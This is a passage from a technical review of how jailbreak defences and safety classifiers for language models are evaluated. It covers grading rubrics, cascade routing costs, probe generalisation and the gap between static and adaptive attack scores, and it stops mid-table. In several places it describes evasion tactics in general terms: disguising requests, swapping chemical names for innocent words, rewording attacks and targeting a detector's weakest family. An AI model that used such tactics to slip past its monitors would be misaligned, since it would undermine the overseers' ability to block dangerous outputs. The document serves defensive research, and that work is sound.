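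Many jailbreaks also make the model less capable, a loss that Nikolić and colleagues named the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured it for two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. They applied the attacks to difficult but harmless multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, because their answers are known. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

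With four options per question, guessing would give 25% accuracy. The milder attack therefore preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other preserved about 15%. An attacker who used the second would get past the defence but receive advice little better than chance, at least if the loss on exam questions carries over to weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests to them that attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

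### Grading against an unprotected model's answer

Both Anthropic papers grade answers by comparing them with those of an unprotected model. Sharma and colleagues collected answers to each forbidden question from a model trained only to be helpful. A language model used these answers to write a rubric listing the key points of a useful answer. A second language model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer under test. In the red-teaming programme, an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the unprotected model's average score.

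The cut-off strongly affects the result. At the half-score cut-off, nine red-teaming reports had substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the team required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report met that standard on more than five.

The same team scored its recorded attacks by different rules. A language model first decoded any disguised text. An answer counted as a success if it wasn't a refusal, answered the original question, and covered at least two distinct harmful topics and at least 25% of the topics in the unprotected answers. The success rates of 86% and 4.4% use these rules, so they can't be compared directly with a rate based on half the unprotected score.

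The red-teamers who scored best under rubric grading often asked for very long answers, which earned points through volume, or reworded a question until it was nearly innocent. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers scored much higher than their usefulness warranted. They think the grading, rather than the classifiers, was the weakest part of the system, and that the attackers had found it. They also report that rubrics sometimes fail to separate general knowledge from actionable instructions, which can produce errors in both directions.

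Sharma and colleagues also checked how often harmful text reaches the user before the output classifier stops an answer. They used 10,000 answers to recorded attacks, of which their system blocked 96.7%. Where the output classifier had done the blocking, they cut the answer where the user would have stopped seeing it and graded what remained. They found 117 harmful fragments, or 1.17% of all the attacks, which is more than a third as many as the 3.3% that weren't blocked.

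### How often graders are wrong

Mu tested six automated graders against human judgements on two sets of question-answer pairs. The first set has 400 pairs, including refusals. The second has 330 pairs with the refusals removed, which leaves the harder cases. People judged 73 of those 330 to be successful jailbreaks. Five of the graders need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that differences between them would reflect their methods.

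JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each, agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's rubric came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The grader from JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, agreed on 85.5% of the second set, but of the answers it marked as successful, people judged only 64.7% successful.

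A grader is itself a detector, so its errors affect a measured success rate in the same way that a classifier's errors affect a flag rate. If s is the true success rate among the graded answers, then

measured rate = s × (grader's TPR) + (1 − s) × (grader's FPR)

Mu's published figures for the second set imply that the JailbreakBench grader has a TPR of about 75% and an FPR of about 12%, while JADES has a TPR of about 92% and an FPR of about 4%. Suppose a defence blocks 950 of 1,000 attacks, and 10 of the 50 answers that get through are really harmful.

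| Grader | Harmful answers counted | Harmless answers counted | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |
| JADES | about 9 | about 2 | about 1.1% |
| JailbreakBench | about 8 | about 5 | about 1.2% |

The measured rates are close to the true ones because the errors partly cancel, but well over a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench grader are false. These errors matter more for a defence that makes the model give vague answers than for one that blocks answers. If all 1,000 attacks got an answer and 10 of the answers were harmful, the JailbreakBench grader would report a success rate of about 12%, and JADES about 5%. The result of comparing a classifier that blocks answers with a model trained to give evasive ones could therefore depend heavily on the grader.

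Mu's results warrant some caution because the sets are small and in English only, and the best graders differ by about a dozen pairs. The JADES team created the first set, which could favour their grader, but JADES also led on the second set, which the developers of a competing grader created. Mu counted partially successful jailbreaks in the first set as successes, and a stricter definition might change the graders' ranking. Wang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success.

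The rubric grader from the Anthropic papers is not among the six, so its error rates remain unknown. When few attacks succeed, an expert can check the successes by hand. Cunningham and colleagues found a success rate of about 1.4% for their best probe on some 7,000 recorded exchanges, so an expert could find the grader's false positives by reading roughly 100 answers. To find harmful answers the grader missed, the expert would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers it graded harmless.

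## Routed fraction: how much traffic reaches the expensive classifier

The routed fraction is the share of traffic that the first stage of a cascade sends to the second. It largely determines what the second stage costs to run. Unlike a refusal rate, it includes exchanges that the system still answers normally, so most users never notice the routing. At worst, their answer pauses while the second classifier runs.

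### The cost formula

Every exchange passes through the first stage, and only routed exchanges incur the cost of the second. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages per exchange and r is the routed fraction, then

total cost = c₁ + r × c₂

The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything as long as r is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and routed about 10% of traffic to it. With the second stage's compute set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, matching the share the paper reports.

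Routing less traffic could therefore have saved at most 23% of the compute. A lighter first stage could save far more, and the final system uses a probe, which needs almost no compute. That system routed about 5.5% of production traffic in December 2025, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055. This is 7.9 times less than 0.433, in line with the "roughly 8x" that Cunningham and colleagues report. Both cascades have a second stage trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, so they are fairly comparable. The larger savings that the team reports over its older systems also include changes unrelated to cascades.

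| Routed fraction | Total cost, first stage costing a third of the second | Total cost, probe as first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.343 | 0.010 |
| 5.5% | 0.388 | 0.055 |
| 10% | 0.433 | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.533 | 0.200 |

The routed fraction matters much more when the first stage is a probe than when it is a language model. Doubling it from 10% to 20% raises the total by 100% with a probe and by 23% with a language model.

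In offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade of this kind could stop more recorded attacks than its second-stage classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. This implies a routed fraction of about 1%. The fraction measured in production was 5.5%, which means the cascade uses about 18 times less compute than running the same classifier on everything. The difference between the two fractions could come from the traffic, a more cautious routing threshold or both.

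The formula also assumes routed exchanges are of average length. Language models use more computation on longer texts, and a probe that scores every token has more chances to route a long exchange than a short one. If routed exchanges were three times as long as the average, 5.5% of exchanges would contain 16.5% of the tokens, and the second stage would use about three times the estimated computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a similar formula in the 2025 study of probes and retrained layers, and they note that the actual computation depends on the distribution of prompt lengths. Counting the routed fraction in tokens instead of exchanges would remove most of this error.

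### What the second stage does with a routed exchange

In the first cascade, the second-stage classifier made the final decision. In the probe-based system, the final logit for a routed exchange is a weighted sum of the probe's logit, with weight 0.55, and the classifier's, with weight 0.45. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm. If the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%, the final logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a probability of 33%. If the classifier gives it 1, or 73%, the final logit is 1.55, a probability of 82%. Combining the scores helps when the two detectors make different mistakes, since an exchange that only one of them misjudges can still be classified correctly.

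The final system refused 0.05% of queries and routed about 5.5% of traffic, so it refused roughly one in 110 routed exchanges. Routing the other 109 used some computation and perhaps caused a short delay.

### Measuring it on harmless traffic

Like any flag rate, the routed fraction depends on the share of attacks in the traffic. In live traffic, attacks are so rare that it almost equals FPR₁, the first stage's FPR at the routing threshold. In a test set that is half attacks, it is the average of FPR₁ and TPR₁, the first stage's TPR at the same threshold. The table compares two first stages that both route 5.5% of harmless exchanges:

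| Traffic | Routed fraction if TPR₁ is 98% | Routed fraction if TPR₁ is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Live service, 0.02% attacks | 5.52% | 5.51% |
| Test set, 50% attacks | 51.75% | 32.75% |

A developer who relied on the test set's figure of 51.75% would overestimate the cost of the second stage by a factor of nine. The test set also makes the worse first stage look much cheaper, because it misses attacks and so routes fewer exchanges. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid both errors by counting only harmless examples in their cost formula, assuming that attacks are a negligible part of production traffic.

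The harmless examples also have to resemble real traffic. The harmless set in that study included OR-Bench's borderline prompts, so a threshold that routes 10% of the set would probably route less of an ordinary service's traffic. A service for chemists might route more, since its users' harmless questions are more likely to look suspicious.

Sample size is less of a problem for the routed fraction than for the refusal rate. With 11,000 harmless exchanges, a routed fraction of 5.5% is 605 exchanges, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.1% to 5.9%.

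### The first stage limits the whole system

The second classifier never sees an attack that the first stage fails to route. If the system treats unrouted exchanges as harmless, then

system TPR = TPR₁ × share of routed attacks that the second stage flags

The last factor can't exceed 1, so the system's TPR can't exceed the first stage's. The same limit applies to Anthropic's final system, where the probe alone classifies unrouted exchanges, as long as the blocking threshold is higher than the routing threshold. Unrouted exchanges all score below the routing threshold, so the system then lets them all through.

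Suppose a first stage routes 98% of recorded attacks and 5.5% of harmless traffic to the second stage. Attackers then find techniques that the first stage recognises less well, and it routes only 60% of the new attacks. The second stage still flags 95% of the attacks it receives.

| | Recorded attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Routed fraction of harmless traffic | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| First-stage TPR | 98% | 60% |
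| System TPR | 93.1% | 57% |
| System TPR with a perfect second stage | 98% | 60% |

The system now misses 43% of attacks instead of 7%, and even a perfect second stage would reduce that only to 40%. The operator would not notice this change from the routed fraction. If a million exchanges contain 200 attacks, the first stage routes 120 of them instead of 196, so the routed total falls by 76 out of about 55,000. Chance alone makes that total vary by about 230 between batches of a million exchanges.

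A developer can always lower the routed fraction by raising the routing threshold, but this may also lower the first-stage TPR and can never raise it. A first stage that routes nothing uses the least compute but makes the second stage useless. The routed fraction is therefore informative only when a paper also reports the first-stage TPR at the same threshold and names the attack set and traffic used to measure the two figures. Together, the two figures give one point on the first stage's ROC curve.

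Cunningham and colleagues report the routed fraction for both of their cascades, but they don't give a figure for the first stage's TPR at either routing threshold. For the earlier cascade, they say only that the first stage flags "the vast majority" of internal test attacks. Some indirect evidence suggests that the probe's TPR on recorded attacks is high. When their best probe ran alone, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, only about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded. A threshold that routes 5.5% of production traffic is presumably much lower and should miss fewer attacks.

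That evidence concerns attacks written against other defences. Red-teamers attacking the final system itself found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. This suggests that getting a useful attack past the probe is not easy. However, the count covers the protected model and both stages together, so we can't calculate the first-stage TPR for these new attacks from it.

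### Trading computation for detection

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how detection changes with the routed fraction. The second stage was always their strongest classifier, which is as large as the protected model and uses the most compute. They tried the less compute-intensive detectors from their single-stage comparison as first stages. For each one, they varied the share of prompts sent to the second stage and calculated the cascade's compute use and log-space AUROC. They counted any prompt that the first stage did not send on as harmless.

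The probe with a running average and the single retrained layer came out best. Either could cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. The retrained layer generally detected more, but the probe did best when the total budget was below 5% of the protected model's computation. The cost formula explains the change of order, because whatever the first stage uses is no longer available for the second. With the study's illustrative costs, the budget leaves room for these routed fractions:

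| First stage | Its own cost | Routed fraction within a 5% budget | Routed fraction within a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| Separate classifier costing 9% | 9% | over budget | 1% |

Within a 5% budget, the retrained layer could send fewer than one in a hundred harmless prompts to the expensive classifier, while the probe could send nearly five. The probe was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but routing more prompts made up for this.

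At some routed fractions, the cascade scored slightly higher than its strongest classifier did alone. This is surprising because the weaker detector only filters out prompts before they reach the stronger one, and the team did not average the two scores. They attribute the gain to the two detectors making largely uncorrelated errors. With a low enough routing threshold, the first stage screens out many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged, but very few attacks that it would have caught.

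In an invented example, a strong classifier scores 100,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks, and flags 1,000 of the harmless prompts and 950 of the attacks. The developer then adds a first stage that routes 20% of harmless prompts and 99% of attacks to the strong classifier. If the two stages' errors are independent, only 200 of the 1,000 false alarms remain, along with about 940 of the 950 detections. The FPR drops from 1% to 0.2%, while the TPR drops by about one point. The developer can then lower the second-stage threshold until the FPR is back at 1%, which may catch more attacks than before. If the two stages shared all their errors, the first stage would route all 1,000 false alarms and the cascade would not reduce the FPR.

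Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this improvement on a fixed test set may not carry over to a system under attack. Nobody wrote the recorded attacks to evade the first stage, so those that get past it do so by accident. An attacker needs only prompts that reliably fail to trigger the first stage, and a weaker detector may be easier to fool. In the example, the cascade loses only ten detections because the first stage flags 99% of the attacks. If new attacks cut that rate to 60%, the cascade would catch at most 600 of the 1,000 attacks, while the strong classifier alone might still catch most of them. The team adds that even a small loss of first-stage quality on ordinary test data could give an attacker a significant advantage.

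They also found that a cascade with a high routing threshold can do worse than its first stage alone. One likely reason is the scoring, which covers FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a log scale. A cascade that routes 1% of harmless prompts can never flag more than 1% of them, so in the upper half of that range it can't catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, as the first stage alone can. They expected better results from designs that keep the first-stage score, as the 2026 system does, or that let the first stage sort prompts into harmless, harmful and unsure and pass on only the unsure ones.

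### Routing by uncertainty

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a version of the last idea. Their probe reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. These include ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so the task is broader than jailbreak detection. They trained the probe on synthetic conversations and tested it on six outside datasets.

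Their cascade ranks all conversations by probe score and sends the k% closest to the median to a language model. For k = 10%, these are the conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The system averages the probe's and language model's scores for the routed conversations and keeps the probe's score for the rest. They also tried routing the highest or lowest scores, and replacing the probe's score with the language model's, but found routing around the median with averaging the most consistent.

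Combining the probe with a language model gave a higher ROC-AUC than either alone for every language model except the most expensive, Llama 3.3 70B. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model read only the 40% of conversations the probe was least certain about, the two together did as well as that model reading every conversation. Adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model improved the result even though that model was worse than the probe, which again suggests that their errors only partly overlap. At an FPR of 1%, however, the probe alone caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is fit to refuse users directly, and recommend the probe as a first filter.

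The researchers chose the 40% as a budget and did not measure it from traffic. Half of the examples in their test sets are high-stakes, so the median probe score falls roughly where the two classes meet and the probe is least sure. In a service where 0.02% of exchanges are attacks, the median exchange is ordinary. Routing the exchanges that score closest to the median would send the language model almost entirely harmless conversations, while the probe alone would decide nearly every attack.

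A developer could instead centre the band on the blocking threshold. If only 0.05% of exchanges score above that threshold and are blocked, the 5.5% ranked closest to it are the 5.5% with the highest scores. For rare attacks, routing by uncertainty therefore selects the same exchanges as routing by suspicion unless the routed fraction is extremely small.

The two rules differ more when harmful cases are common. The second stage can clear any false alarm from the first under routing by suspicion, but it can't clear the confident ones under routing by uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues accept this, and say their design tolerates many false alarms from the probe as long as most fall in the uncertain region, though some may not. The probe classified a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". Neither rule helps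 with an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless, and the team found that humour or harmless surrounding text can lower the probe's score for a high-stakes conversation.

### Routing by topic

OpenAI's first stage asks a different question, whether a conversation is about a dangerous subject at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier monitor for biological threats. A fast classifier decides whether content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model decides which category of a threat taxonomy the answer falls into, if any, and whether the user may see it. The card gives figures for each tier, from tests that OpenAI ran for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent:

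| Tier | Task | Recall (TPR) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from other conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous from other biology conversations, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system's TPR can't be calculated by multiplying the two recalls, which gives about 80%, because they were measured on different sets of conversations. The topic classifier's 96% is a share of all biology conversations, nearly all of them presumably harmless, rather than a share of attacks. A plainly worded question about a pathogen may be easier to recognise as biology than the average biology conversation, and a disguised one much harder. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard set that includes jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so it probably understates performance on typical attacks. The topic classifier's recall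 on attacks still limits the system's TPR, but the card doesn't report that recall.

A false positive from the topic classifier sends an unrelated conversation to the monitor, and OpenAI pays for the extra computation. If the monitor then wrongly flags a conversation, the user loses a legitimate answer. About a third of the monitor's flags on the difficult examples were wrong. OpenAI says it prioritized recall and accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

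The table doesn't give the routed fraction, which depends on how much of the service's traffic is about biology. If that were 3%, and the classifier's precision were the same on live traffic, the routed fraction would be 0.03 × 0.96 / 0.737, or about 3.9%. A better topic classifier could lower this to 3%, but no further without missing biology conversations, since it has to route questions from students and researchers too. A first stage that detects jailbreaks, like Anthropic's, isn't subject to this limit.

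In return, a topic classifier may be harder to evade. An attacker who presents a dangerous question as legitimate research changes its apparent purpose, but the question is still about biology, so it still goes to the monitor. To avoid that, the attacker has to hide the subject itself. Some attacks do this. The ones that led Anthropic to adopt exchange classifiers, for example, replaced the names of chemicals with innocent words.

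According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first tier now combines topic classifiers with classifiers that read the model's activations, and content goes to the second tier if any of them flags it. Adding a detector under this rule can raise but never lower the first-stage TPR and the routed fraction. Suppose two first-stage detectors each catch 60% of new attacks and route 4% and 3% of harmless traffic. Together they route 84% of the attacks (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they miss the same ones. They route between 4% and 7% of harmless traffic, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

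The Astra card reports only the combined performance of the two tiers. An end-to-end figure avoids the mistake of multiplying recalls from different tests, and it accounts for attacks that the first tier failed to route. To decide which tier to improve, a developer would still need the first-tier TPR on the same attacks.

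## Why static scores can fail to predict robustness under attack

Researchers who treat a static score as evidence of robustness rely on two premises:

1. The true-positive rate (TPR) on the attack set estimates how often the detector flags attacks from the same source as that set.
2. Future attacks will resemble the ones in the set.

If both hold, the TPR predicts what share of future attacks the detector will flag.

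The first premise, about sampling, holds if the set is a fair sample and nobody has used it to train or tune the detector. The second is about what attackers will do, and collecting more attacks from the same source can't show whether it is true.

A static score can overstate a guardrail's robustness if the model was trained on the test prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guardrail models on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that developers had trained some of the models on the public prompts.

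The gap probably overstates the effect of familiarity. All but ten of the new prompts are attacks, while the public set includes hundreds of harmless prompts, so the two accuracies are measured on different mixes of prompts. Many of the new prompts also present a harmful request as research or business work, which would make them harder to classify even if they weren't new. Another model, Granite Guardian 3.2, lost only 6.5 points, but a detector that does badly on both sets would also have a small gap.

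A static score can also fail to predict robustness because the deployed system differs from the one scored. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifiers themselves worked. A score computed offline from saved exchanges can't reveal such bugs.

The second premise can fail in two ways. First, attacks may change for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as users starting to paste in longer documents. Researchers can measure much of this ordinary distribution shift with further fixed test sets. Second, an adaptive attacker looks for whatever this particular defence misses, so no test set recorded beforehand can represent the resulting attacks.

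### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured distribution shift for linear probes that read prompts. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The data included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests and instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

In standard five-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits all the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for each part. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all datasets except one and tests on the missing one, so the probe has never seen a prompt from that source. Fomin compared the two methods on four open models:

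| Model whose activations the probe reads | ROC-AUC, cross-validation | ROC-AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the areas listed for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. For Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt outranks an attack rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation also hides large differences between datasets. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, without training on it, while the probe for the smaller Qwen model caught none.

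One explanation is that the probes learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. If every email in the training data is harmless, a probe can score well by classifying anything in email format as harmless. This shortcut works as long as the test emails come from the same collection.

Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features that each ideally stand for one concept. For each feature, Fomin compared its weight in a probe trained on all the data with its weight when one dataset was missing:

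retention = the smallest value, over all omitted datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature that detects something common to all attacks should have a retention near 1, meaning that it keeps nearly all its weight when a dataset is missing. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was missing. The share of features below the cut-off ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. A separate classifier could tell from these features which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

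This shows that shortcuts were available and that the probe used some of them, but not that they caused the gap. Removing the 14 features changed the area by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better, and none improved leave-one-dataset-out results by more than 0.7 points. Deleting the directions in activation space that best identify datasets made the results 1.75 points worse, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that distinguishes the datasets therefore seems to help distinguish attacks too.

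Part of the gap may come from how the area is calculated. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a different probe for each held-out dataset, and the pooled area compares scores from all of them. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, its harmless prompts can outrank the other's attacks even though each probe ranks its own prompts well. Fomin reports that the best threshold varied widely between probes, so this effect could matter. Accuracy on single datasets, which doesn't involve pooling, also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

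False alarms varied just as much. At the default threshold, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of harmless instructions from Dolly but 17.4% of Enron emails, when each dataset was unseen in training. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, thresholds set on Dolly also transferred badly to real users' prompts.

Attacks also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, lowered the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

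The retraining worked because widely shared jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector still recognised most of each week's attacks and could learn from them. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it. They also simulated part of the timeline by sampling jailbreaks from a website according to their popularity. The result is good evidence that a static score goes out of date even without an adaptive attacker, but the size of the loss applies only to one year of public jailbreaks.

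### Longer prompts and reworded attacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks under several kinds of distribution shift. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on very long prompts, known jailbreaks or reworded attacks. They set each threshold on separate validation data that contained only short prompts.

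The table gives the share of attacks that five of the 16 detectors missed:

| Detector | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
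| Attention probe over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The windowed version takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which avoids much of the dilution described earlier for mean probes. The two versions differ by only 1.4 points on short attacks, but on very long prompts the windowed one misses 3.0% and the other misses 87.9%. A researcher with only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer the windowed version.

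The running-average probe has low miss rates partly because it flags so much. It flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the windowed probe. These rates move in steps of about 1.6 points, which implies a sample of only about 61 conversations, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. No detector in the study was best on every set.

The last column is a static test by the definition used so far, although Kramár and colleagues call it "adaptive red teaming". A language model reworded each short attack once, without feedback from the detector. They found that an earlier version with repeated feedback was more complicated and not significantly better. The windowed probe's 42.5% miss rate therefore shows how badly it handles one kind of unfamiliar wording, and an attacker who studied the probe might evade it more often. Google has since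 deployed probes based on this work, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Attacks chosen to fit the defence

The harm from an adaptive attacker can be much greater than the harm from ordinary shift, because a static TPR is an average and the attacker doesn't have to attack the average. Suppose an attack set contains families of attacks, where family i makes up a share qᵢ of the set and the detector flags a share dᵢ of it. Then

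static TPR = Σ qᵢ × dᵢ

whereas an attacker who finds the weakest family faces a detection rate equal to the smallest dᵢ.

Suppose a test set contains 100 equally common attack families, and a detector catches 99% of attacks in 99 of them and 20% in the last. The detector's static TPR is 98.2%. If the weak family doubles its share through ordinary drift, the TPR falls to 97.4%. If an attacker discovers the weak family and uses only that, detection falls to 20%. The attacker may also find a family that isn't in the test set.

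A defence with a high static TPR can still offer some protection, because the attacker must first find the attack family that the defence detects poorly. The search takes time, and each flagged attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the attacker. The amount of protection depends on how quickly attackers learn from failures and whether they share what works, and static TPR doesn't measure either.

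Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported near-zero attack success.

Smaller gaps appear in work on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the most successful static attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% with Qwen3 4B and by 11.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B. Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, because the static attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks took more computation and ran on only 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset".

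*AutoDojo* (2026) presents a program that generates injection attacks against a given defence. Many defences held up well against a static attack, but the program brought attack success back to "nontrivial levels" against most of them. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any defence, so it would have had a near-zero success rate against every defence tested on that model, whether or not the defence worked.

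### Whether the ranking survives

Static scores that are too optimistic may still rank defences correctly if new attacks are harder for every defence by about the same amount. The ranking is less likely to hold if attackers look for each defence's own weak point. In the example above, the detector with a weak family has a static TPR of 98.2%, so it ranks above one that catches 95% of every family. Against an attacker who finds each detector's weakest family, the ranking reverses, because the first detector catches 20% of attacks and the second still catches 95%.

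*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers one of the few direct comparisons between static scores and robustness under attack. Language models attacked one another, revising their prompts after each failure, and the study counted the rounds until an attack succeeded. A model's score is the number of rounds that other models need to break it, minus the number it needs to break them. Five of the models also have a rank on TrustLLM, a static benchmark. The last column of the table uses the published figures to rank these five only by how many rounds other models need to break them.

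| Model | TrustLLM rank | GuardVal rank | Rank by defence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The first two rankings are close, with a rank correlation of 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, though Zhang and colleagues present the differences between them as evidence of the limits of static benchmarks. Both swaps come from the attacking half of the score, and ranking the five models by defence alone gives the same order as the static ranking.

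This is encouraging for static tests, but it covers only five models. GPT-4 and Llama 2 also have identical averages against seven of the eight attacking models, which looks like a copying error, so their order depends on a single figure. The figures cover only misinformation, and Zhang and colleagues found that rankings changed between subjects. The test also measures how models refuse on their own, without separate detectors.

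Ranking the Gemini study's 16 detectors by their miss rates on short attacks and on reworded attacks gives a rank correlation of about 0.57. For short attacks and very long prompts, it is about 0.47. A detector's static rank on familiar attacks therefore gives some information about its rank on unfamiliar ones, but not enough to choose between detectors with similar ranks. This is a rough check, and the correlations are hard to interpret because the detectors' false-positive rates differ, and a detector that flags almost everything will rank well on every attack set.

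Rankings can also depend on the kind of attack. At similar false-positive rates on harmless data, Fomin's Llama probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and LlamaGuard caught 28.9%, but on plainly harmful requests LlamaGuard caught 97.4% and the probe 64.7%. A researcher could therefore put either one first by changing the mix of jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests in the test set. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews several larger comparisons, including one of 19 attacks against nine defences, and reports that they consistently found no best overall defence.

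In the prompt-injection study with static and adaptive attacks, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences that looked strongest on the static benchmark. The average for all defences on Qwen3 4B was 41.8%, so at least one of these defences seems to have done worse than average. The results of Nasr and colleagues can't be used to rank defences because, as they point out, robustness figures for different defences in their study aren't necessarily comparable.

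Simulated network defence has a similar problem. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) examines a benchmark in which programs protect a computer network from an automated attacker. One trained defender scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against another. Three published tables rank defenders against the standard attacker alone. The order might change against another attacker, but neither these tables nor one defender's drop in score can show whether it would.

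### Counting vulnerabilities in live tests

The natural way to validate a static score is to compare it with the results of live red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues report live results for four versions of Constitutional Classifiers, using a vulnerability discovery rate:

discovery rate = high-risk vulnerabilities found / red-teaming queries submitted

A high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that draws sufficiently detailed answers to most of the target questions, so the grader's errors affect the vulnerability count. The query count includes only queries from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else.

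Dividing by the number of queries corrects for campaigns of different sizes, but rates based on small counts are still uncertain. The intervals below treat each count as a Poisson variable, as in the earlier sections for false alarms.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
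| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
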